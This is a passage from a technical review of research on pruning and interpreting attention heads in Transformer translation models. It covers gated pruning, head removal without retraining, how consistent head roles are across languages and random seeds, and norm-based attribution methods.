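The double bracket equals 1 if the gate is zero and 0 otherwise. For gates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0, the L0 norm is 2, because two gates are nonzero. Lowering the first gate from 0.9 to 0.8 leaves the norm at 2, so the gradient is zero and provides no signal to keep lowering the gate. The norm changes only when a gate reaches exactly zero, where it jumps and has no gradient. Trying every combination of open and closed settings for 48 gates would mean testing about 280 trillion models.

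Penalising the sum of the gates instead would give a usable gradient, but it would also shrink the gates of useful heads. Training could even reduce this penalty without changing the output, by halving a gate and doubling that head's block of W^O.

### The Hard Concrete distribution

The solution comes from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, who used it to prune individual weights and neurons. They make each gate random and train the probability that it is open, which can change smoothly even though the gate itself can be exactly zero. For every training batch, the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each gate and computes

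$$s=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha}{\beta}\right),\qquad \bar{s}=s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma,\qquad g=\min(1,\max(0,\bar{s}))$$

The first formula gives a number between 0 and 1. Each head has a learned parameter, log α, that shifts this number up or down, and the fixed temperature β controls how strongly the values gather near 0 and 1. The second formula stretches the range to extend slightly below 0 and above 1. The third sets values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1. The resulting distribution is called the Hard Concrete distribution.

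Louizos and colleagues set γ to -0.1, ζ to 1.1 and β to 2/3. With these settings and a log α of -1, three different draws give three kinds of gate:

| u | s | After stretching | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.06 | -0.03 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 1.09 | 1 |

Once u is fixed, the gate is calculated from log α by ordinary arithmetic, so the training software can compute how a small change in log α would have changed the gate and therefore the loss. Only draws that aren't clipped provide this signal.

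The probability that a gate is open has a simple formula:

$$P(g\neq 0)=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\alpha-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

For the gate in the table, β log(0.1/1.1) is 2/3 × (-2.40), or -1.60. The probability is therefore sigmoid(-1 + 1.60) = sigmoid(0.60), which is about 0.65. Training would have to lower log α to about -4.5 to bring the probability down to 0.05.

### The training objective

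Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of open gates, which replaces the L0 norm as the penalty. If all 48 gates had a probability of 0.65, the penalty would be about 31. The full objective is

$$L(\theta,\phi)=L_{\mathrm{xent}}(\theta,\phi)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{h}P(g_i\neq 0)$$

where θ stands for the model's ordinary parameters, φ for the gate parameters, and L_xent for the usual translation loss. The coefficient λ sets the price of a head. If λ is 0.01, closing a fully open gate pays off only if it raises the translation loss by less than 0.01.

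Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model, added the gates and continued training. Each value of λ produced a separate model with its own number of heads. In every model the gates ended up almost fully open or almost fully closed, although the penalty only pushes them towards closed. Voita and colleagues attribute this to the noise in the gates, which discourages middle values. After training, they could fix each gate at 0 or 1 and use the model as a standard Transformer with fewer heads.

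When the researchers pruned encoder heads, they froze the decoder and trained only the encoder and its gates. Otherwise the decoder might have learned to do the work of the missing heads, such as telling subjects from objects, and an encoder head that once mattered would have looked dispensable. The remaining encoder heads and feed-forward networks could still take over such work.

### How few encoder heads are enough

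On the English-Russian WMT data, keeping 10 of the 48 encoder heads was enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On subtitles, keeping 4 heads was enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. The encoder has six layers, so at least two layers of the 4-head model had no heads left and passed no information between tokens.

Voita and colleagues then examined the heads that remained in the subtitle models. A model with 17 heads still had all the roles they had identified, which were positional, syntactic and rare-word. With fewer heads, some positional heads also started to track syntactic relations, and a single head could perform several functions, such as pointing from subjects to verbs and from verbs to objects. Voita and colleagues concluded that positional and syntactic heads are the most important for translation because they are the last to be removed.

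### Pruning the decoder as well

In a second experiment, the researchers put gates on all 144 heads. They also trained models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models.

| Data | Encoder / decoder / decoder-encoder heads | Share removed | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 / 48 / 48 | 0% | 29.6 (full model) | |
| WMT | 14 / 31 / 30 | 48% | 29.62 | 29.47 |
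| WMT | 12 / 21 / 25 | 60% | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| WMT | 8 / 13 / 15 | 75% | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| WMT | 5 / 9 / 12 | 82% | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles | 48 / 48 / 48 | 0% | 32.4 (full model) | |
| Subtitles | 27 / 31 / 46 | 28% | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| Subtitles | 13 / 17 / 31 | 58% | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| Subtitles | 6 / 9 / 13 | 81% | 32.27 | 31.84 |

Pruning removed encoder heads first on both datasets and kept decoder-encoder heads longest, as one would expect, since they are the decoder's only link to the source sentence. The smallest WMT model kept a tenth of its encoder heads and a quarter of its decoder-encoder heads. On subtitles, the model with 28 heads scored slightly higher than the one with 61, so differences of a few hundredths of a point mean little.

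The pruned models beat those trained from scratch in all seven comparisons, by up to 0.5 BLEU. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few. They note that this fits earlier work on model compression, including *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Training with many heads therefore seems to help a model find a good solution, even if the finished model needs only some of them. The gap is modest, though, and a small model trained from scratch still keeps at least 96% of the full model's score.

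### Removing heads without retraining

Michel and colleagues used a larger model, which other researchers had trained to translate English into French. Its encoder has 96 heads, 16 in each of six layers. They removed one head at a time, without further training, and translated a news test set on which the full model scores 36.05 BLEU.

Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the BLEU score significantly at the 1% level. Four lowered it by 0.31 to 0.53 points, and four raised it by 0.15 to 0.24. With 96 tests at that level, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so most of the eight are probably real. The effects also partly carried over to other text. When Michel and colleagues repeated the removals on noisy, informal sentences, the correlation between the two sets of effects was above 0.5.

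They next removed all but one head from a layer, treating each layer separately. The table gives the change in BLEU for the encoder. For the middle column, they chose the best head to keep and measured the change on the same test set. For the last column, they chose the head on that set but measured the change on the next year's.

| Encoder layer | Chosen and measured on the same set | Measured on a new set |
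|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1.31 | -1.96 |
| 2 | -0.16 | -0.57 |
| 3 | +0.12 | -0.45 |
| 4 | -0.15 | -0.30 |
| 5 | +0.02 | -0.32 |
| 6 | -0.36 | -0.67 |

Keeping only one head in a layer caused no significant loss on new text in half of the 18 cases across the encoder and decoder. Michel and colleagues concluded that one head is often enough. This needs some qualification for the encoder, where reducing any layer to its chosen head lowered the score on new text by at least 0.3 BLEU. Leaving only one head in the last decoder-encoder layer lowered the score by 18.9 BLEU, far more than in any encoder layer.

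Finally, they removed heads from the whole model, starting with those that had the lowest gradient scores. Removing up to 20% of the heads caused no noticeable loss in quality, but quality fell sharply when they removed more.

### Why the two limits differ

The 20% limit applies to all three kinds of attention together, and is partly due to decoder-encoder attention. Michel and colleagues also pruned each kind separately. Translations still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of the encoder's self-attention heads left, but removing more than 60% of the decoder-encoder heads degraded translation catastrophically.

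Both groups reduced an encoder to about a fifth of its heads. Michel and colleagues' model lost about 6 BLEU, while Voita and colleagues' model lost 0.15. The models and languages were different, but the most obvious reason for the gap is that Voita and colleagues let the encoder adapt as they removed heads.

How heads are chosen also matters. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, compared several methods on one 72-head German-to-English translation model. Their own method learns an importance score for each head, adds random noise to the scores and keeps the user's chosen number of heads, K, with the highest results. The selection is soft early in training, so that gradients can reach every score, and gradually hardens until exactly K heads remain.

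They used this method in two ways. First, they kept the trained model's parameters fixed and learned only the scores. With 24 heads left, the model scored above 20 BLEU, but when heads were removed by the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, it could not produce meaningful output. Neither method retrained the model, so the difference came only from the choice of heads. Second, they trained the model and the scores together, and could then remove all but 4 heads while losing 4.2 BLEU. At almost every level of pruning, methods that prune during training, including that of Voita and colleagues, did better than methods that prune afterwards.

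The 20% limit is therefore partly a limit of the gradient score, which can miss what happens when many heads disappear together.

Li and colleagues also found that encoder self-attention disappeared when fewer than 16 heads remained. The 4-head model, which still scored about 30 BLEU, therefore exchanged no information between source tokens in the encoder, and the decoder had to combine the source words by itself. The model was small and trained on a modest amount of spoken-language data, so the result may not hold for long, complex sentences. Still, it shows how much encoder attention can be removed when the whole network can adapt.

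### A less successful repeat

Behnke and Heafield (2020), in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, ran the code of Voita and colleagues on English-German, with 4.56 million sentence pairs and a model of the same size. The results were much worse than in the 2019 English-Russian experiment, where removing 60% of heads lowered BLEU by only 0.24. On English-German, removing 22% of all heads lowered BLEU by 0.3 on average, removing 53% lowered it by 2.0, and removing 67% lowered it by 4.3. Behnke and Heafield continued training for as long as they had trained the original model and tried other learning rates, but the scores didn't recover. They offer no explanation. The number of heads that can be removed without much loss may depend on the language pair, the data or unidentified training details.

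The number of remaining heads is also hard to control through the coefficient λ. Li and colleagues found that it doesn't fall steadily as λ rises. In one case, raising λ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 reduced the number of heads from 30 to 11, so a researcher could easily miss the range where roles start to disappear.

Behnke and Heafield had more success with pruning early in training, an approach encouraged by Michel and colleagues' finding that important heads emerge early. They trained a model briefly, removed its least confident heads, reset the other parameters to an early checkpoint and repeated the cycle before training the model fully. In a small English-German model, they removed 36 of the 48 encoder heads and lost 0.2 BLEU. When the same pruned structure was trained from new random parameters, the loss was 0.6 BLEU.

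Their criterion would probably remove the rare-word head early because its confidence is low. If so, the small loss suggests that a model can translate well without it. However, they didn't report the roles of the remaining heads, and another head could have learned to attend to rare words after each reset.

### From "pruned last" to "important role"

Each value of λ gives a separate model, so the experiment did not track heads being removed one by one from a single model. "Pruned last" means that heads with these roles were still present in the models with the fewest heads. Inferring from this that the roles are important has several weak points.

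Training continues during pruning, so the surviving heads change. Voita and colleagues labelled each head by what it did after pruning. A syntactic head in the 17-head model may have been syntactic all along, or it may have taken over the role from a head that was removed. Survival is therefore better evidence that a role matters than that a particular head does. If heads did take over syntactic roles, the evidence for those roles is stronger, because an encoder that keeps tracking objects after losing the heads that used to do it presumably benefits from the information. But the benefit may be small, since the models with fixed attention patterns described earlier had almost no room for syntactic heads and translated nearly as well.

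A role could also survive by chance. If four heads tracked the same relation and pruning kept 17 of the 48 heads at random, at least one of the four would survive 84% of the time, whereas a lone rare-word head would survive only 35% of the time. The 17-head model still contains every role, but this is less surprising for roles that several heads share. A stronger test would compare the survival rate of specialised heads with that of all the others over several pruning runs.

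Redundancy causes the opposite problem in ablation experiments. Suppose heads A and B both tell verbs about their objects.

| Heads removed | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|
| A | 0.0 |
| B | 0.0 |
| A and B | -1.5 |

When two heads have the same role, removing one at a time makes both look useless, although the model needs one of them. Michel and colleagues allow for this by calling a head "redundant given the rest of the model" if removing it makes no difference. Pruning with gates handles this case better, because after one of the two gates closes, closing the other hurts performance. However, which head survives may be arbitrary, so a closed gate doesn't show that the lost head had no role. A tester who suspects redundancy can remove all the heads with the same role together and compare the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of other heads in the same layers.

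The last difficulty is that BLEU hardly changes when errors affect only a few words. An encoder that stays "within 0.15 BLEU" could therefore have lost a head that the model needs for certain verb endings. Contrastive tests can detect such damage, as they did for ambiguous words in the models with fixed patterns, but the pruning experiments of 2019 measured only BLEU. Running a contrastive test for agreement on the 10-head model would show whether removing the other 38 heads caused agreement errors that barely affect BLEU.

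Even so, the heads with high relevance scores in the unpruned model were of much the same kinds as those that survived pruning. This agreement between two quite different measurements supports the view that positional and syntactic heads are useful in these encoders, though it doesn't establish that translation requires them.

### Gates on a frozen model

A newer method keeps the learned gates but drops the retraining. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, freeze a language model, give every head a gate G between 0 and 1, and train only the gates. They minimise

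$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)-\lambda\sum_{i}\sigma^{-1}(G_i)$$

where x is a prompt, y is the correct continuation, and σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped so that it can't grow without limit. They fit the gates twice from the same starting point. A positive λ nudges every gate towards 1, and a negative λ nudges it towards 0. A head that makes no difference follows the nudge, while a head that matters resists it in one direction.

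| Type of head | Gate when nudged towards 1 | Gate when nudged towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating (helps with the task) | High | High |
| Interfering (harms the task) | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and repeated each fit with ten random seeds. Removing facilitating heads hurt performance and removing interfering heads improved it, which confirmed the classification. But the classification depended heavily on the seed. On a set of grammar tasks, 68% to 73% of the heads were facilitating in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% were in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several different sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's function depends on which others are active. In the toy example, one run would keep A and another would keep B. The classification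 varied less between runs on mathematics, where 18% to 38% of the heads were facilitating in every run.

The gates show which heads matter for a task but not what those heads compute, so their roles still need a separate test. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same three types of head in a method for correcting overconfident errors in language models.

Nam and colleagues applied the method only to language models, but applying it to a translation encoder would take just 48 gates. Because the encoder and decoder would both be frozen, no role could move to another head. Fitting the gates several times with different seeds would distinguish heads that the model always needs from heads that can replace one another, which a single pruning run can't do.

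An extension of the method, which trains one set of gates to preserve performance on one dataset while destroying it on another, could also address the weakness of BLEU. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, such gates reduced accuracy at forming plurals from 98% to 0% when the prompt described the task in words, but only to 92% when it gave examples. For a translation encoder, the first dataset could contain ordinary sentences and the second could contain sentences whose verb endings depend on a distant subject. If the gates closed the heads that point from verbs to subjects, this would link the role of those heads to errors in verb endings.

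## How consistent the roles are across languages, models and training

A role can be consistent across encoders, if separately trained encoders each develop a head with that role, or across languages, if one head does the same job for every language that a shared encoder reads. The four encoders that Voita and colleagues trained are evidence of consistency across encoders, but they read only English sentences. Zhang and colleagues tested consistency across languages, using German, French and Romanian sentences as well as English ones.

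### One model for six directions

A single standard model with 144 heads was trained to translate between English and German, French and Romanian, in both directions. A token at the start of each source sentence specified the target language. German and French each had 2.5 million sentence pairs, and Romanian had 0.9 million.

Zhang and colleagues then made a copy of the model for each direction, trained it further on that direction alone (fine-tuning) and pruned it with learned gates. For comparison, they trained six ordinary bilingual models.

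| Model | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Six bilingual models | 27.59 |
| Shared model | 28.11 |
| Shared model, fine-tuned for each direction | 28.82 |
| The same, after the stronger of two pruning settings | 28.54 |

The six pruned models kept between 49 and 64 heads each, and 45 heads were kept in all six. Six random selections of those sizes would have, on average, less than one head common to all of them. All six models started as copies of the same trained model, so the overlap shows that different translation directions rely on the same heads of a shared model, but not that separate training runs would produce matching heads.

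### Positional and rare-word heads

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for a positional head at 80%, rather than the 90% used in 2019. In the encoder, two previous-token heads, in the second and third layers, and a next-token head in the second layer met the threshold in all six translation directions. A fourth head, in the first layer, met it as a previous-token head only from English into German and French. This agreement is unsurprising, because the relative positions of the previous and next tokens are the same in every language.

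Fine-tuning left these heads essentially unchanged, but pruning removed some of them and turned other heads into positional ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that positional attention is so easy to learn that it readily moves between heads, which would let the role persist even when a particular head is removed.

The evidence for the rare-word head is weaker here than in 2019, when its largest weight fell on one of the two rarest words over 50% of the time for WMT text. Here the figure was 36% for both French directions, 33% for English-German, 31% for German-English, 26% for English-Romanian and 19% for Romanian-English. Even 19% is above the chance level of 8% for a 24-token sentence, but attending at random to one of ten content words would give 20%.

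The two lowest scores both involve Romanian, which had the least training data. If memorisation explained the scores, Romanian should have higher scores, because sentences should be easier to memorise when there is less data. This evidence against memorisation is weak, though, because the Romanian test sentences also come from a different year.

### An object head for English but not for German

Zhang and colleagues tested for syntactic heads using the same four relations and 10% margin over the positional baseline as in 2019. They found 17 syntactic heads in the fine-tuned encoders, 10 of which tracked objects in at least one translation direction. None of the 17 tracked the same relation in all six directions, and six heads passed the test in only one. Decoder heads were more consistent, with four tracking the same relation in every direction.

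Two encoder heads show how much the results can vary. The table gives their accuracy from verb to object.

| Translation direction | Head in the third layer | Head in the fifth layer |
|---|---|---|
| German-English | 6% | 46% |
| French-English | 43% | 44% |
| Romanian-English | 44% | 48% |
| English-German | 65% | 53% |
| English-French | 51% | 45% |
| English-Romanian | 54% | 48% |

The third-layer head is the best object head in the encoder for all three directions out of English, yet it almost never finds a German object. Word order is probably part of the reason. In the German sentences, objects most often come directly before the verb, while in the other three languages they most often come one or two places after it. A head that attends to words to the right of the verb would miss many German objects. Word order can't be the whole explanation, because the object often follows the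 verb in German main clauses too.

The target language also seems to affect encoder heads. Before fine-tuning, all six directions use the same parameters, so the encoder receives the same input for an English sentence whatever the target language, except for the language token at the start. But the best verb-to-object accuracy was 60% for translation into German, 49% into French and 46% into Romanian. The German and French test sets come from the same three years of news, so differences in the text are unlikely to explain the gap between them.

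Whether a language has an object head can depend on the baseline, a fixed-distance guess. In the shared model, the best head found 42% of German objects and 43% of French ones, but only the German result counted as syntactic, because the baseline is harder to beat for French objects. No encoder head passed the object test for French-English in the shared, fine-tuned or bilingual model.

Accuracy also varies between separately trained models with English as the source. The bilingual English-German model reached 57% from verb to object and 69% from object to verb. The English-Russian WMT model of 2019 reached 78% and 73%, although it had the same architecture and a similar amount of data.

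### Interference between languages

Zhang and colleagues use "interference" to mean a loss of accuracy in specialised heads when one model handles several languages with different characteristics. They test for it by comparing the best head in each bilingual model with the best head in the shared model after fine-tuning.

| Translation direction | Verb to object: bilingual / shared | Object to verb: bilingual / shared |
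|---|---|---|
| German-English | 58 / 46 | 46 / 44 |
| French-English | 40 / 44 | 41 / 38 |
| Romanian-English | 46 / 48 | 60 / 57 |
| English-German | 57 / 65 | 69 / 59 |
| English-French | 55 / 51 | 51 / 56 |
| English-Romanian | 53 / 54 | 61 / 50 |

The shared model has the lower accuracy in 7 of the 12 comparisons, so the evidence for interference in encoder heads is mixed. The two averages are almost equal from verb to object, but the shared model's is 4 points lower from object to verb. The evidence is clearer for decoder-encoder heads that link the current word of the translation to its source word. Their accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points in five of the six directions and stayed the same in the other.

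Each comparison also uses only one bilingual model. Retraining it from a different random start might change a head's accuracy by several points, so without such repeats it is hard to attribute a small gap to the extra languages.

The fine-tuned models still translated better than the bilingual ones in all six directions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the shared vocabulary gives them better vectors for infrequent words. A model can translate better while its object heads become less accurate, so head accuracy is a poor measure of translation quality.

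### Are specialised heads really the last to go?

Voita and colleagues reported that pruning removes specialised heads last. Zhang and colleagues' stronger pruning setting removed 9 of the 17 syntactic heads in the encoder.

| Number of translation directions in which the head is syntactic | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 1 |
| Two or more | 4 | 7 |

Heads with a syntactic role in several directions survived more often. Some of the others may have passed the test once by chance, since the researchers tested many combinations of head, relation and direction.

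Pruning removed 9 of the 17 syntactic heads, but whether that is a high share depends on how many encoder heads it removed overall. The pruned models lost 62% of their heads on average, but that figure combines all three kinds of attention. When Voita and colleagues removed 60% of all heads from their WMT model, the encoder lost 75% of its heads. If the encoders here lost a similar share, syntactic heads survived almost twice as often as encoder heads in general (47% against 25%).

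The table also allows a less favourable reading, because it has one mark per head for six pruned models. If a mark means that all six models removed the head, the 53% of syntactic encoder heads that are marked should be compared with the share of all 144 heads that all six removed. That share is at most 56%, since the English-German model alone kept 64 heads. Syntactic encoder heads would then have little or no advantage over the average head in the whole model.

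The two studies also labelled heads at different times. Zhang and colleagues identified the roles before pruning and recorded which heads were removed, while Voita and colleagues examined what the remaining heads did afterwards. Both results can therefore be correct. In the shared encoder, pruning removed six of the ten object heads but kept four, so the role survived. In the decoder, two heads pointed from subjects to verbs in all six directions, and pruning removed only one of them, as one would expect if they were redundant.

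### A more distant source language

*Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* compares the importance of heads, not their roles, but it includes Korean alongside German, French, Italian and Spanish. One model with 96 encoder heads translates all five languages into English. The English references are the same for every source language, so the BLEU scores are comparable.

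The researchers removed heads one at a time without retraining. At each step, they tested removing each remaining head and chose the one whose removal lowered BLEU least. Ranking all 96 heads this way takes 4,656 rounds of translation per language. Removing about 30% of the heads lowered BLEU only slightly, and the most important heads were largely the same for all five languages.

There were a few exceptions, including one encoder head that ranked as very important for Korean but unimportant for Spanish. Korean normally puts the verb at the end of the sentence, so the head might track a relation that matters more in Korean, but the study didn't examine what the head attends to.

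### Training again from a different random start

A model's parameters start as random numbers set by a seed, and none of these translation studies retrains the same encoder with several seeds to see whether the same roles appear. The six bilingual models of Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence, since they were trained separately and all but the French-English one developed an encoder head that passed the object test. But the models differed in language as well as in starting parameters.

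Researchers have directly tested decoder-only language models for consistent head roles across training runs. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports retraining a small model with three more seeds. Every run produced a current-token head and at least one previous-token head.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked previous-token heads during the training of Pythia language models in four sizes, with nine seeds for each. The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their location was less predictable, and in the smallest model they tended to form in one of two layers, depending on the seed. A claim such as "the third layer contains the previous-token head" may therefore be false for a retrained model, even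 if the model always develops such a head.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared whole attention patterns without first assigning roles to heads. They trained up to 50 copies of each design. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each retrained model, measured by the cosine similarity of their attention weights, and averaged these similarities over all the retrained models. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth.

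A similarity of 0.70 is lower than it sounds, because heads that behave very differently can still score well above zero. In a language model, where tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, a perfect previous-token head and a head that spreads its attention evenly have a similarity of 0.54 on a ten-token text. This falls to 0.30 on a 50-token text, which may partly explain why Bali and colleagues measured less stability with longer prompts.

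The training method also mattered. Switching from the Adam optimiser to AdamW, which steadily shrinks a model's weights during training, made heads more similar across seeds in the deeper models and hardly changed prediction quality. Heads varied most across seeds in the middle layers. If the same is true of translation encoders, positional heads in the early layers should be easier to find again after retraining than syntactic heads higher up. Matching heads between encoders trained with different seeds would test this.

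### When heads become unequal

Michel and colleagues examined how differences in importance between heads develop during training. They took a German-to-English model with six layers of eight heads and, after each epoch (one pass through the training data), removed increasing shares of its heads in order of gradient score.

In the first two epochs, BLEU fell linearly with the number of heads removed, so removing a low-scoring head reduced it about as much as removing a high-scoring one. From about epoch 10, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85% to 90% of its BLEU score. Michel and colleagues concluded that heads start out about equally important and that the important ones emerge early, though not immediately.

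Alternatively, the heads may already have differed in the first two epochs, but the gradient score ranked them badly. Removing random sets of heads at the same stage would help to distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also pooled encoder and decoder heads and didn't track roles, so it can't show whether positional heads form before syntactic ones.

### A theory of specialisation in stages

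Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, offer a mathematical model in which similar heads separate during training. Each input is a sequence of random vectors, one of which also contains a hidden signal. The model has to pick out that vector. Its output is the average over H heads:

$$\hat{y}(X)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{softmax}(Xk_h)^{T}X$$

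The rows of X are the tokens, and head h learns only k_h. The head gives more weight to tokens that better match k_h. The signal is a mixture of a few fixed directions, in proportions that vary between sequences.

Training has two phases. In the first, all heads turn towards the average signal and remain nearly identical. In the second, they separate, starting with the direction in which the signal varies most and then moving to those where it varies less.

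The second phase starts later because the heads are initially almost unaligned with these other directions. Random alignments between vectors of length D are around 1/√D. If an alignment doubled at every step, it would take about 7 steps to grow from 1/100 to 1 when D is 10,000, and about 10 steps from 1/1,000 when D is a million. The delay therefore increases only with the logarithm of D.

When this model has two varying directions and the ordinary softmax, its heads specialise in the four combinations of plus and minus, so each one responds to a mixture of both directions. Heads tend to learn one direction each only under a different softmax that normalises the weights across all heads together. A real head that seems to track two relations could be responding to a similar mixture.

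The model is heavily simplified, with one attention layer, no output projection, no residual connection and a synthetic task. Its queries don't depend on the input, so a head can't adapt its query to each word, as a syntactic head must. The theory fits the two regimes that Michel and colleagues observed, but it doesn't predict which roles a translation encoder will learn or in what order.

### Translators without an encoder

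Large language models can translate without an encoder, and here too a few heads have outsized effects. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked for them in 20 translation directions, ten into English and ten out of it. They gave each model a prompt with five example translations and then spoiled the examples in one of two ways:

- They replaced the translations with correct ones in a mixture of other languages, which hid the target language.
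- They replaced them with unrelated sentences in the right language, which hid the fact that the task was to preserve meaning.

Next, they replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct next token rose. Only 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1% of the total, stood out, and they were largely the same in all translation directions. The heads that restored the target language were mostly different from those that restored meaning. In the language model Gemma 3 12B, only 13% of the heads in the top 5% for either role were in the top 5% for both.

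Switching off 1% of the language heads made Gemma mix several languages when translating out of English. It still wrote in English when translating into English, probably because its training data was mostly English.

These roles differ from the ones researchers have found in encoders. A positional or syntactic role describes where a head attends in the source sentence, while Lasnier and colleagues classify heads by how their output affects the next word, so a language head could have almost any attention pattern. A bilingual model's encoder also has no target language to choose, and it never processes example translations or the translation in progress. Researchers could find out whether any of the heads that preserve meaning also have a syntactic role by testing whether they attend to subjects and objects.

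## What attention weights leave out

The tests for positional, syntactic and rare-word heads all rely on the assumption that the token with the largest attention weight is the source of the head's information. But that token may contribute very little, and above the first layer its position already contains information from other words.

### Weights and vector lengths

A head's output for token i is a sum with one term for each token it attends to:

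$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

The attention weight α_ij scales f(x_j), which is token j's vector transformed by the head's value matrix and its block of the output matrix. (Some implementations add the constant b^V.) In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measure each token's contribution by the length of the scaled vector, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖. They call this norm-based analysis because a vector's length is its norm.

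| Token | Weight | Length of transformed vector | Length of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |

The largest weight in this invented example falls on A, but B adds about three times as much to the output.

In BERT, the lengths of the transformed vectors varied enough to matter. For the average head, the standard deviation was 22% of the mean, and in the most variable head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The separator that BERT places after each passage often received a large weight, but its transformed vector tended to be short when the weight was large (a rank correlation of -0.69). Kobayashi and colleagues take this to support an earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (a correlation of -0.06).

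Differences in vector length are much less likely to change which token contributes most in a sharp head, where one weight is far larger than the rest, than in a diffuse one. If a head gives one token a weight of 0.8, any other token has at most 0.2 and would need a transformed vector at least four times as long to contribute as much. If the two largest weights are 0.24 and 0.19, the second token's vector only needs to be about 26% longer.

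### The effect on word alignment

The evidence from translation concerns decoder-encoder attention, which can be compared with human word alignments that match each translated word with its source word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English models from five random starts. They aligned each English word with a German word in two ways, choosing either the one with the largest weight or the one with the longest term. The table gives the alignment error rate, which is lower when the results are closer to the human alignments.

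| Measure | Word the decoder is producing | Word the decoder has just taken in |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, average over layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Norms, average over layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Weights, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Norms, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |

The columns differ because the decoder takes in one word while producing the next. When it takes in "a" and produces "student", the earlier layers attend to the German for "a" and the later ones to the German for "student".

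Norms gave better alignments in all four comparisons. Their best result also beat one dedicated alignment program, fast_align (error rate 28.4), but not another, GIZA++ (21.0).

The improvement came mainly from the end-of-sentence token, which often had large weights but short transformed vectors. Voita and colleagues ignore this token when they test encoder heads, so their tests avoid part of the problem. The alignment results don't show how much of the problem remains among ordinary words.

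### Long vectors can cancel out

When a head adds its vectors together, even a long one can be mostly cancelled by the others. Suppose a head adds (3, 0), (-2, 0) and (0, 1), which gives (1, 1). The first vector is the longest, but the second cancels two-thirds of it.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore measure how close each term is to the output. They apply this to the whole attention step, including the residual connection and layer normalisation, with all heads added together. If T_i(x_j) is token j's term in that larger sum, its contribution is

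$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1-\|y_i-T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1-\|y_i-T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)}$$

where y_i is now the output of the whole step and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's numbers. In the example, the output has a length of 2 by this measure, and the three terms lie at distances of 3, 4 and 1 from it. The third term therefore gets all the credit. This is debatable too, because removing the first term would change the output more than removing the third.

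The distance measure did somewhat better than norms on word alignment. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) applied it to the fifth decoder layer of a German-to-English model, aligning source words with the word the decoder is producing. The error rate was 38.8 for the distance measure, 41.4 for norms and 47.7 for attention weights.

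### How much the heads change a token's vector

Because of the residual connection, even a head with a very regular attention pattern may hardly change a token's vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, calculated what share of the attention step's output comes from other tokens. For BERT, the share is 97% when calculated from attention weights alone, 85% when vector lengths are also taken into account, 22% when the residual connection is added, and 19% when layer normalisation is added as well.

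They suggest this is why researchers can remove or overwrite many heads with little effect. A translation encoder may mix tokens more than BERT does, because BERT's training partly rewards reproducing the input words. The share was also higher in BERT models with fewer layers, reaching 37% in the smallest.

### Attending to position 5 is not attending to word 5

From the second layer onwards, each vector that a head reads also contains what heads in earlier layers added to it. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, list the 2019 study by Voita and colleagues among those that treat attention between positions as attention between words. They write that some of these studies' conclusions "may be worth re-examining".

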